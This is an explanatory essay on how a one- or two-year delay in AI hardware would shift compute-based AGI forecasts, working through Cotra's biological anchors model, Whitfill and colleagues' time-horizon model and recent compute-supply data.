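# How a one-to-two-year hardware delay changes compute-based AGI forecasts

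## How a compute-based forecast turns a hardware delay into a later date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Forecasters have tried to predict when it will arrive using surveys of researchers, prediction markets, and projections of computing power, or "compute". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic form of compute-based forecasting, in which the forecaster projects when the available compute will match an anchor point, typically an estimate of the computing capacity of the human brain.

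A compute-based forecast depends on chips, power and data centers arriving on schedule. If the hardware comes one or two years late, the forecast date also moves later, but not necessarily by the same amount, because software keeps improving in the meantime. Forecasters disagree about how far better software can make up for the missing hardware.

### What goes into the forecast

A compute-based forecast starts with the amount of computation that the forecaster thinks would be enough for an AI to reach a stated milestone. The forecaster then projects how available computation will grow, usually by extending the trend of past years. The forecast date is when the projection reaches the required amount.

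Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations that installed chips can perform for AI work. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research organisation Epoch AI, projects that if current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will take about 10^29 FLOP to train. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to perform that many operations.

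Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the physical compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) follows the convention that one algorithm is twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. The paper cites an early measurement by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained open-source image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold.

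Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from better algorithms. If a company doubles its chips and its researchers halve the compute needed for a given result, its effective compute quadruples. Forecasters usually state the requirement for AGI as effective compute because a fixed number of FLOP yields more capability every year.

The arrival date is the date a model predicts for reaching its milestone, so it means very little unless the milestone is named. Milestones differ between models, and the choice can move the date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

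One reason to base AI forecasts on compute is Epoch AI's argument that researchers will probably devise the missing algorithms faster than industry can build the missing hardware, which would make hardware the limit on progress. But Epoch AI also accepts that we cannot predict from compute trends when general intelligence will arrive. Nobody knows how much more compute it would take, and attempts to estimate the requirement from the brain or from evolution have given wildly different answers. This uncertainty is a serious weakness in the forecast arrival dates, but it matters much less for estimating how far a hardware delay would move them.

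### The arithmetic of a schedule slip

The standard test is a schedule slip, in which physical compute stops growing for one or two years and then resumes its old growth rate without catching up. A complete stop is the simplest case, but a slowdown can cause the same delay. If physical compute grows at half its usual rate (measured in doublings) for two years and then returns to the old rate, it ends up exactly as far behind as it would after one year of no growth.

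Suppose that effective compute still has to double *G* times before it meets the requirement. Physical compute doubles *h* times a year, and algorithmic progress contributes a further *a* doublings a year. Since effective compute is a product, the doublings add up, and it grows by *h* + *a* doublings a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, add compute growth and algorithm growth in the same way. Without a delay, the wait until arrival is

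*T* = *G* / (*h* + *a*).

Now let physical compute stand still for *d* years. By the new arrival date, *T′*, algorithms have had the whole period in which to improve, while hardware has had *d* years less:

*aT′* + *h*(*T′* − *d*) = *G*.

Solving for *T′* gives

*T′* = *T* + *d* × *h* / (*h* + *a*).

The fraction *h*/(*h* + *a*) is the pass-through, the shift in the arrival date divided by the length of the hardware delay. A pass-through of 1 means that the whole delay shows up in the arrival date, and 0 means that none of it does. In this simple case it equals the hardware's share of the growth in effective compute. (The derivation is plain algebra from the definitions, not a result published by any of the forecasters.)

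If physical compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 2x a year, then *h* = 2 and *a* = 1, so effective compute doubles three times a year and the pass-through is 2/3. A milestone 12 doublings away would normally take four years. If hardware stalls for the first year, algorithms provide one doubling that year and the remaining 11 take three years and eight months, so the milestone arrives 8 months late. If hardware stalls for the first two years, 10 doublings remain after the stall, and the milestone arrives after five years and four months, which is 16 months late.

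The result does not depend on *G*. A milestone 24 doublings away also moves by 8 months, so two forecasters who disagree by decades about the requirement can still agree about the effect of the slip. The shift is smaller if the milestone is already very close when the stall begins, and zero if it was reached before then. For example, a milestone half a doubling away would have taken two months without the stall but takes six with algorithms alone, so it moves by only four months.

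The 4x in the example is Epoch AI's figure for the yearly growth in training compute since 2010. The 2x for algorithms is a round number on the low side. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of 3x to 60x a year, which would reduce the 8 months to between 7 and 3.

The example may also overstate how much training compute a hardware delay removes. Training compute has grown faster than the stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the installed capacity of leading AI chips grows 2.3x a year, and individual frontier training runs use only about 2.5% of that capacity. A lab short of new chips could therefore keep its training runs growing for a while by moving chips from other work. If the stock stops growing for a year but training's share of it keeps rising at the usual rate, training compute loses about 1.2 doublings instead of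 2, and the example's shift falls from 8 months to about 5. However, this may leave less compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

### Delays that heal and delays that grow

Some hardware delays do not fit the schedule slip, such as one whose backlog is later cleared. For example, chip factories might keep working while data centers fall behind. Companies could then end up with "too many chips and not enough operable server farms", a worry that The Week's *Data centers* attributes to the Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant. Once the buildings open, the stored chips start running together and physical compute jumps back to its old path. Milestones due before the catch-up still arrive late, but later ones barely move, apart from the time it takes to train a model on the new machines.

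A component shortage can end in a similar way if suppliers overbuild. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that investors are already considering this possibility. But cheap memory alone would not restore the lost compute, because the chips would still need power and a building.

A growth slowdown, by contrast, is a lasting fall in the yearly growth rate of physical compute. In a 2025 essay on lead times (the wait between planning a project and using its result), Epoch AI describes how this could happen. Renting chips takes almost no time and buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year, but building a data center takes one or two years and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. It estimates that this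 would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that the size of the effect is uncertain, since xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, far less time than a project of that scale typically takes.

When compute growth slows, the loss keeps growing, so distant milestones are delayed most. Whitfill and colleagues find this pattern in a model of the length of task that AI can complete, using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delays are longer for harder tasks.

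The table compares the shift in arrival date for a near and a distant milestone, using the growth rates from the worked example.

| Shape of delay | Milestone 12 doublings away (normally 4 years) | Milestone 24 doublings away (normally 8 years) |
|---|---|---|
| One-year schedule slip | 8 months | 8 months |
| One-year stall, backlog cleared before year 4 | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Growth slowdown from 4x to 2x a year | 2 years | 4 years |

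As of late 2026, a hardware delay of a year or two is plausible because memory chips, electricity and finished data centers are all scarce. The memory maker SK Hynix expects the shortage of its products to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The chief executive of its rival Micron expects supply to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028" than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports an International Energy Agency finding that transmission projects can take three to five times as long as renewable power plants, which take one to five years. Data center projects are also waiting longer to start construction. Those that broke ground in the year to the third quarter of 2026 did so just over two years after they were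 announced, compared with about 18 months for earlier projects, according to GlobalData figures in IT-Online's *ESG, infrastructure constraints put AI progress at risk* (2026). Analysts at Bernstein consider only about 35% of the planned US pipeline credible, as Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* reports. Capacity is still growing, however, and the large AI sites that the International Energy Agency tracks went from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years. Developers also announce far more than they build, so a cancelled project does not necessarily put capacity below trend. Forecasts of how long the shortages will last differ. According to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, component shortages will ease by late 2027 or early 2028, while power will be the more persistent constraint.

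### What the simple formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that growth rates at the arrival date equal those during the slip. If they differ, the shift is the number of doublings lost in the slip divided by the number gained per year around the arrival date. In the example, a one-year slip loses two doublings. Suppose that when the milestone comes into reach, physical compute is growing only 2x a year, with algorithms still at 2x. Effective compute then gains two doublings a year instead of three, and the shift is a year instead of 8 months. If algorithms have instead sped up to 16x a year by then, with hardware back at 4x, effective compute gains six doublings a year and the shift is only 4 months.

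If a model's hardware path already includes a slowdown, the shift in its forecast also depends on whether the delay postpones that slowdown. In the case where growth falls to 2x a year, the full-year shift assumes that the fall comes on its original date. If the fall also comes a year late, physical compute ends up only one doubling behind, and the forecast shifts by 6 months.

The more contentious assumption is that algorithms do not slow when compute is short. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that test new ideas, and Epoch AI expects a slowdown in compute to lead to fewer or smaller experiments and so fewer discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines which innovations account for the gains so far and finds that some pay off only at large scale, so the gains also need continued investment in compute. If algorithms stop improving whenever hardware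 does, there is no progress during the delay and the pass-through rises to 1. The example's 8 months become 12, and its 16 months become 24.

The published models differ mainly in whether algorithmic progress depends on compute. Whitfill and colleagues tie it to the compute available for experiments, so a hardware delay also delays algorithmic progress. In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, which Sarma and colleagues call the most influential framework of its kind, algorithms improve on a schedule that doesn't depend on compute.

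## Biological anchors, where algorithms improve on their own schedule

Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) while she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. She forecasts transformative AI (TAI) by estimating the year in which an AI project could afford to train a "transformative model". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the report, defines this as a single model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

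### The compute requirement

Cotra first estimated how much computation the training run would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had trained such a model, so she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has no single answer, so she used six, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs between birth and the age of 32. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. The other four anchors start from the brain's processing speed, and Cotra calculates their training requirement as

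training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α.

*F* is the computation that the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. *P* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and *K* and α convert that number into an amount of training data. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Cotra puts *F* at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. In the three neural network anchors, *P* is about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. The genome anchor sets *P* to the number of bytes in the human genome.

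Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to write grammatical English gets useful feedback almost word by word, so its horizon may be about a second. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations, in which case its horizon could be years. The requirement is proportional to *H*, so this unknown alone can change it by a factor of a billion. Cotra therefore split the neural network anchor into short horizons (up to about 17 minutes), medium ones (up to 12 days) and long ones (up to 32 years).

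The table gives her median requirement for each anchor, the weight she put on that anchor, and how fast and how far she expected better algorithms to reduce the requirement.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100x |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 15% | 3 years | 100x |
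| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000x |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000x |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 20% | 2 years | 10,000x |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000x |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. Each anchor has its own probability distribution around the median, and Cotra combined them by weight into a single distribution. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

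### What a project can afford

Cotra expected the computation a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years until it had grown a millionfold. She assumed the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this amount would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year.

Algorithmic progress enters the model separately, as the falling requirement in the table, and depends only on the date. The model omits compute spillover, the part of algorithmic progress that happens only because researchers have more compute for experiments. The requirement therefore halves on the same dates even if physical compute stops growing.

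Cotra's main evidence for the pace of algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, whose 44-fold efficiency gain implies that the compute needed for the same performance halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, depending on the anchor, because researchers can optimise directly for a clear benchmark in image classification, and nobody had an equivalent for a transformative model. She wrote that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" of the model's four main components. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, she described its quantitative estimates as "very much in flux".

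Together, these inputs gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### A slip at the growth rates of the 2020s

Cotra's growth rates are enough to work out a hardware-delay test, though she did not publish one. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) compares the rates she forecast with Epoch AI's later measurements. By his figures, she forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6x a year, with 1.3x from algorithms and about 2.8x (3.6/1.3) from physical compute. Epoch AI measured 3.6x yearly growth in physical compute alone. Algorithms added another 3.0x, and effective compute grew 10.7x a year.

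With the forecast rates, the pass-through is log 2.8 / log 3.6, or about 0.8, so a one-year hardware delay pushes the arrival date back by 9.5 months and a two-year delay by 19 months. With the measured rates, the pass-through is log 3.6 / log 10.7, or 0.54, so the same delays push it back by 6.5 and 13 months.

The shift gets smaller even though physical compute grew faster than Cotra expected, because algorithmic progress exceeded her forecast by much more. The measured 3.0x is in line with other estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three with halving times of six to eight months, or 2.8x to 4x a year. The hardware figure is less settled. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, which would raise the shift for a one-year delay to about 7 months.

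The forecast of 3.6x a year is much faster than the growth Cotra expected after 2025, probably because she thought spending would rise unusually quickly before then. From 2025, she projects that falling chip prices add 0.4 doublings a year and rising spending adds 0.5, so physical compute grows by 0.9 doublings, or about 1.9x, a year. Algorithms add another half a doubling a year for the anchors whose compute requirement halves every two years. The pass-through is therefore 0.9/1.4, or 0.64, and each year of hardware delay shifts the AGI forecast by about 8 months. For the short-horizon and genome anchors, whose requirement halves every three years, the shift is about 9 months.

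### The same slip with arrival in 2052

None of these growth rates would still apply at Cotra's original median date. A training budget that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches 1% of American GDP in the early 2040s. From then on, physical compute grows by only 0.44 doublings a year, nearly all of it from cheaper chips. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* similarly argues that real-world compute will double much more slowly once budgets grow only as fast as the economy.

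Algorithms may also have stopped improving by then. If they halve the compute required every two years, they reach the 1,000x reduction that Cotra allowed for the medium-horizon anchor in 20 years. The gains could therefore end in the 2040s, though they might taper off more gradually. The table shows how much a one-year hardware delay shifts a 2052 arrival date if algorithms are still improving at full speed, and if they have stopped.

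| What the delay does to hardware | Algorithms still halve the requirement every two years | No algorithmic gains left |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hardware schedule runs a year late | 6 months | 12 months |
| A year of growth around 2030 disappears for good | 11 months | 24 months |

In the first row, physical compute in 2052 is where it would otherwise have been in 2051, so it is 0.44 doublings behind. In the second row, the strict schedule slip, it is 0.9 doublings behind because growth was faster when the stall happened. Algorithms have finished improving by then, so hardware alone must make up those 0.9 doublings. That takes two years, so the pass-through is 2. A hardware delay can therefore postpone the arrival date by more than its own length if compute growth slows between the stall and that date.

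The first row is the better guide to Cotra's model because of her spending rule. A company that falls a year behind on spending around 2030 reaches 1% of GDP a year late, then spends what it would have spent anyway. By 2052, the only remaining effect of the delay is higher chip prices. If the delay came from a shortage of power or buildings and chip prices had returned to their old path, the 2052 date would hardly move.

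An earlier arrival date avoids most of this. In 2022 Cotra revised her median to 2040, before spending would reach its cap, and her original growth rates then give a delay of about 8 months. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based forecasts now centre on the 2030s. But the rapid growth in real spending may end sooner than she assumed. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that growth in physical compute will fall from 3.55x a year to 1.4x once AI companies can no longer increase their budgets. Suppose that a one-year stall comes before that slowdown and algorithms improve 3x a year throughout. A milestone reached while compute is still growing fast is then delayed by about 6 months, and one reached after the slowdown by about 11 months.

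### What the shift does to the probabilities

Cotra's forecast is a probability distribution over years, and a delay moves the whole curve later. If the curve moves by *s* years, the new chance of arrival by year *t* equals the old chance of arrival by year *t* − *s*. For a small shift, the chance of arrival by *t* falls by about *s* times the density at *t*, which is how many percentage points that chance gains per year around *t*.

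Cotra's probability of a transformative model rises from 47% by 2050 to 50% by 2052, or 1.5 points a year. These figures are rounded, but the average rise from 10% in 2031 to 50% in 2052 is similar, at 1.9 points a year. A six-month shift therefore lowers the probability by 2050 from 47% to about 46%, a 12-month shift lowers it to about 45%, and a two-year shift lowers it to 43% or 44%.

The effect is proportionally larger for early dates. Around 2030, the forecast probability rises by about 2 percentage points a year. If the delay ends before then and shifts the curve by 9 months, the chance of arrival by 2030 falls from 8% to 6.5%, a drop of almost a fifth. That is large enough to matter to someone preparing for an early arrival. Between 2050 and 2100, the probability rises by only 0.6 points a year on average, so even a full year's shift lowers the 78% chance of arrival by 2100 by less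 than a point.

Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of early arrival because it left out unforeseen bottlenecks, such as regulation. A hardware shortage is one such bottleneck. Anyone who has already lowered the early probabilities to allow for such problems could count the same delay twice by also adjusting for the shortage.

In reality, a hardware delay would probably widen the distribution of arrival dates as well as shift it later. Alexander quotes a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Cotra should have used ranges instead of single values for quantities such as the pace of algorithmic progress. With a range, AI arrives late in the scenarios where algorithms improve slowly and hardware provides most of the growth. A hardware delay would delay AI the most in those scenarios, so the late part of the distribution would move further than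 the early part.

### A small shift beside a large error

A few months is small compared with the apparent error in the original date. Alexander thinks the forecast was about twenty years too late, mainly because Cotra expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year and they actually improved by 200%. He attributes the low estimate to measuring progress on matching AlexNet, which was by then an easy task with most of the simple improvements already made. Later research found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and frontier AI is a hard one.

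By a rough calculation, correcting the algorithm estimate alone moves the forecast about nine years earlier, more than ten times the effect of a one-year hardware slip. Alexander says AI had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude of compute. At 3.6x a year, this takes 22 years from GPT-3 in 2020, which gives a date of about 2042. If algorithms improve 3.0x a year and physical compute still grows at the forecast 2.8x, it takes 13 years and the date is 2033. Much of the remaining error probably comes from the slowdown in Cotra's later growth rates, since slow algorithms pushed the arrival date into the period when spending had reached its cap. Recalculating Tom Davidson's successor model with Epoch AI's growth rates gives 2030.

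The same mistake had a much smaller effect on the delay test. With the measured growth rates in place of the forecast ones, a one-year hardware delay shifts the forecast by 6.5 months instead of 9.5. A model can be wrong by decades about when AI will arrive and still estimate the effect of a hardware delay to within a few months, provided that growth doesn't slow sharply before the arrival date.

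### How far the forecast rests on Moore's Law

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's Law will continue. Moore's Law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though forecasters often use the name loosely for the falling price of computation. If that price keeps falling for long enough, any amount of computation eventually becomes affordable, even the absurd amount needed to repeat the whole of evolution. On this view, the anchors affect the forecast much less than the hardware trend does.

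Alexander replies that this is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor will hit the Earth first. The model is still useful because it works out a date for readers who grant the assumption. He adds that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's Law breaks down, so the assumption did not matter much.

The reply works better for an arrival in the 2030s than for one in the 2050s. Cotra capped the improvement in chip prices at a millionfold, but reaching that cap at her pace takes about 50 years, so it has little effect on her median. By 2052 in her model, cheaper chips provide about nine-tenths of the growth in physical compute, and if they stopped getting cheaper, hardware would almost stop contributing. Recent growth has depended much less on falling chip prices. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023,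 which explains only about a quarter of a 5x yearly increase in training compute. Most of the rest came from companies spending more and training for longer. A near-term forecast therefore depends less on Moore's Law continuing and more on whether companies can turn money into working data centers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubted that compute would determine when AGI arrives. He argued that if deep learning was not going to pay off until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a different approach before then. Such a discovery might not have to wait for more chips, so a hardware delay could have little effect on its timing. Alexander finds that no such change of approach had happened by early 2026 and that compute growth had driven most of the progress since 2020.

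## The time-horizon model, where algorithms improve only as compute grows

In Cotra's model, algorithms keep improving at their usual pace even when hardware stops improving. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends on experiments and fades if compute stops growing, so a one-year hardware delay sets progress back by a full year in the long run.

Their milestone is different too. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, timed skilled professionals on most of them, and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each model's results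 to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. This 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days.

The usual milestone is a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. The tasks used to measure the horizon come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a model could reach a one-month horizon without being AGI.

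### From compute growth to a longer time horizon

The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon, *Y*, depend on effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

*C* is the physical compute used for training and *A* is the accumulated gain from better algorithms. The second equation, a standard one in the economics of research, describes how *A* grows:

*dA*/*dt* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

*E* is the physical compute that researchers use for experiments. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. More compute raises this rate, while past discoveries lower it because researchers find the easy ideas first. If *E* stops growing, further discoveries push the rate towards zero. If *E* grows steadily, *A* eventually does too, with λ/β doublings for every doubling of *E*.

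From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's total research compute (training plus experiments) and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. From this, Whitfill and colleagues infer that *F* is a power law. They estimate its exponent at 0.454, so each doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. If training and experimental compute also grow in step, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute takes twice as long to double, the horizon does too.

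The model also estimates algorithmic progress as the growth in the horizon that physical compute can't explain. That comes to about 3.5x a year, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9x to 37x.

### What a one-year slip costs

Whitfill and colleagues did not publish a schedule slip, but it can be derived from their equations. The derivation starts with a more general case, in which some algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. Physical compute grows by *h* doublings a year and algorithms by *sh* + *r*, where *sh* is compute spillover and *r* comes from everything else.

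A slip of *d* years removes *hd* doublings of physical compute. Once algorithms have settled back into steady growth, it has also removed *shd* doublings of algorithmic gain. Effective compute grows by *h*(1 + *s*) + *r* doublings a year, so the arrival date moves by

*d* × *h*(1 + *s*) / (*h*(1 + *s*) + *r*).

The fraction is the long-run pass-through. Without spillover, *s* is 0 and the fraction equals the hardware share from the simple formula. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, *r* is 0, so the pass-through is 1.

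An appendix to the paper also includes human researchers' contribution to algorithmic progress. OpenAI's staff has grown by about 1.6x a year, and the appendix estimates that halving compute growth would then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. Only the part of growth that depends on compute can fall by half, so that part must be about 90% of the total, for a pass-through of about 0.9. The pass-through stays this high even though researchers get two-thirds of the weight, because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute and add only about 0.4 doublings a year to algorithmic progress.

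Whitfill and colleagues suggest that hiring might slow along with compute, since the same investment pays for both, and the pass-through would then return to 1. That makes sense if investors pull back. But a company that has money and can't get chips could keep hiring, so 0.9 is probably the better figure for a hardware shortage.

The larger uncertainty is how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. The last two rows of the table use assumed growth rates of 4x a year for physical compute and 3.5x a year for algorithms.

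| Source of algorithmic progress | Pass-through | Shift from a one-year slip | Shift from a two-year slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 1 | 12 months | 24 months |
| Experimental compute and human researchers | 0.9 | 11 months | 22 months |
| Half from compute spillover, half independent of compute | 0.76 | 9 months | 18 months |
| All independent of compute | 0.53 | 6 months | 13 months |

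These are long-run figures, and a milestone that is close when the stall begins is delayed less. Labs keep their old chips and go on running experiments, so algorithms don't stop improving at once. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the adjustment has a half-life of some months.

If λ and β are both 1, the algorithmic gain is proportional to cumulative experimental compute. The appendix's estimate of λ/β is 0.95, close to the ratio of 1 assumed here. With compute growing 4x a year, the algorithmic gain normally doubles twice a year. In a year without compute growth, it still achieves 1.25 doublings. This progress shortens the delay less for later milestones, because later experiments use far more compute than those of the stalled year. A milestone originally due one year after the stall begins arrives about 10.5 months late, and one due after four years arrives almost exactly 12 months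 late.

A lab could also offset part of the delay by moving chips from experiments to training. In one robustness check, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of research compute. Doubling that share would cut experimental compute by a ninth. By the same arithmetic, the net gain is about 0.8 doublings of effective compute, which would reduce the long-run shift from 12 months to between 9 and 10. This offsets the delay only if the lab would not have made the same move without it.

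### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model predicts that if algorithms stay the same, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales forms a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from scores on other benchmarks.

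The fit used 30 data points spanning roughly four orders of magnitude of training compute. Each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, but all shared one slope, which explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest models with little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss (a measure of prediction error), which raised the R² to 0.949.

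The paper doesn't treat the evidence as decisive, because it covers only two model families and some flattening remains. A curve that allows for diminishing returns fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Under that curve, additional compute extends the horizon less and less, so a lasting slowdown in compute growth delays progress much more. In the paper's slowdown scenario, AI with a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

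Diminishing returns would hardly matter, however, if the hardware schedule simply slipped by a year. If all algorithmic progress comes from experimental compute, effective compute eventually follows its old path one year late. AI systems then reach each time horizon a year late, whatever the shape of *F*.

The slip depends much more on the second equation, which links algorithms to experiments. The Llama and Qwen test doesn't check that link because it deliberately holds algorithms fixed. The steady growth of compute and time horizons before 2025 doesn't establish the link either, because algorithms that improved at a constant rate on their own would have produced the same straight lines. Whitfill and colleagues say they assume that experimental compute is the only input partly because this is plausible and partly because it simplifies the mathematics. The full-year slip follows from that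 assumption, and evidence on whether research needs compute has to come from elsewhere.

### Why the published delays are longer

The delays that Whitfill and colleagues published are much longer than a year or two because they come from the growth slowdown in OpenAI's spending projections. They assume that compute growth stays at its 2029–2030 rate after the projections end in 2030. The delay to a one-month horizon is four years at 50% reliability and seven years at 80%.

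Slower compute growth delays a one-month horizon more at 80% reliability than at 50%, because AI reaches the higher standard later. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. By the time the 80% horizon nears one month, compute has been growing slowly for years.

A comparison in the METR paper shows why a slowdown causes a much longer delay than a single setback. Kwa and colleagues start from OpenAI's o1, which had a 39-minute horizon, and assume that the horizon doubles every 218 days. Reaching a one-month horizon then takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If the starting horizon were half as long, AI would need one more doubling and would reach one month 0.6 years later. If each doubling took twice as long, all eight would be slower and the delay would be 4.8 years.

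A schedule slip has the same effect as a lower starting point. In the main model, a one-year slip leaves the time horizon about 3.2 times shorter than it would have been, which delays any target by one year, whether that target is a time horizon of a week or a decade. A growth slowdown has the same effect as a longer doubling time, so the delay grows with the distance to the target.

A hardware slip can also combine with a slowdown in compute growth. If growth in physical compute falls from 3.55x to 1.4x a year, as *Slowdown After 2028* projects, progress that would normally take one year takes almost four in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. If a one-year slip comes first and the slowdown still begins on its original date, the lost year of fast growth has to be made up at the slow rate, so milestones after the slowdown begins arrive about 3.8 years later than they would with the slowdown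 alone. If the slip also postpones the slowdown by a year, they arrive only one year later.

Epoch AI's work on lead times suggests that a hardware delay would probably postpone later expansion too. Epoch AI expects investors to fund compute in roughly tenfold steps, and to look at the returns from one step before paying for the next. A data center that opens a year late would also delay evidence of those returns. This makes a full catch-up less likely, though investors already convinced of the returns might not wait.

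Longer lead times can slow compute growth even when every project finishes on schedule. Epoch AI projects that they would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The projection starts from OpenAI's compute in 2025, which Epoch estimated at over $15 billion and growing about 2.2x a year.

The delay in time horizons would be shorter than those five years because chips keep improving. If performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year, as Epoch AI recently estimated, physical compute in 2035 would roughly match the old trend's level for 2032. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI capabilities due in 2032 would then arrive about three years late. Epoch AI did not make this calculation. Epoch AI also considers a smaller effect plausible, with each tenfold increase in scale adding only about four months to the lead time.

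### Whether compute kept pace after 2024

Time horizons have grown much faster since 2024 than before, which gives the theory a harder test. In January, METR (2026) released new estimates based on 228 tasks, with twice as many long ones as before. The 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

If the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, compute growth should also have sped up by a factor of 2.2. Whitfill and colleagues note that OpenAI's research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate until 2025. To match a time horizon that doubles every 89 days, research compute would have had to grow about 17x a year.

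The available figures are far below that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending rose about 2.2x between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Assuming the same 1.49x improvement in performance per dollar, physical compute grew about 3.3x, roughly in line with the old trend. Some of that spending pays for serving customers, so research compute could have grown faster than the total. But most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 already went to experiments, so the research share could not have grown fivefold.

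Evidence from inside Anthropic supports the same conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on more than two months of access to the company's internal data. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

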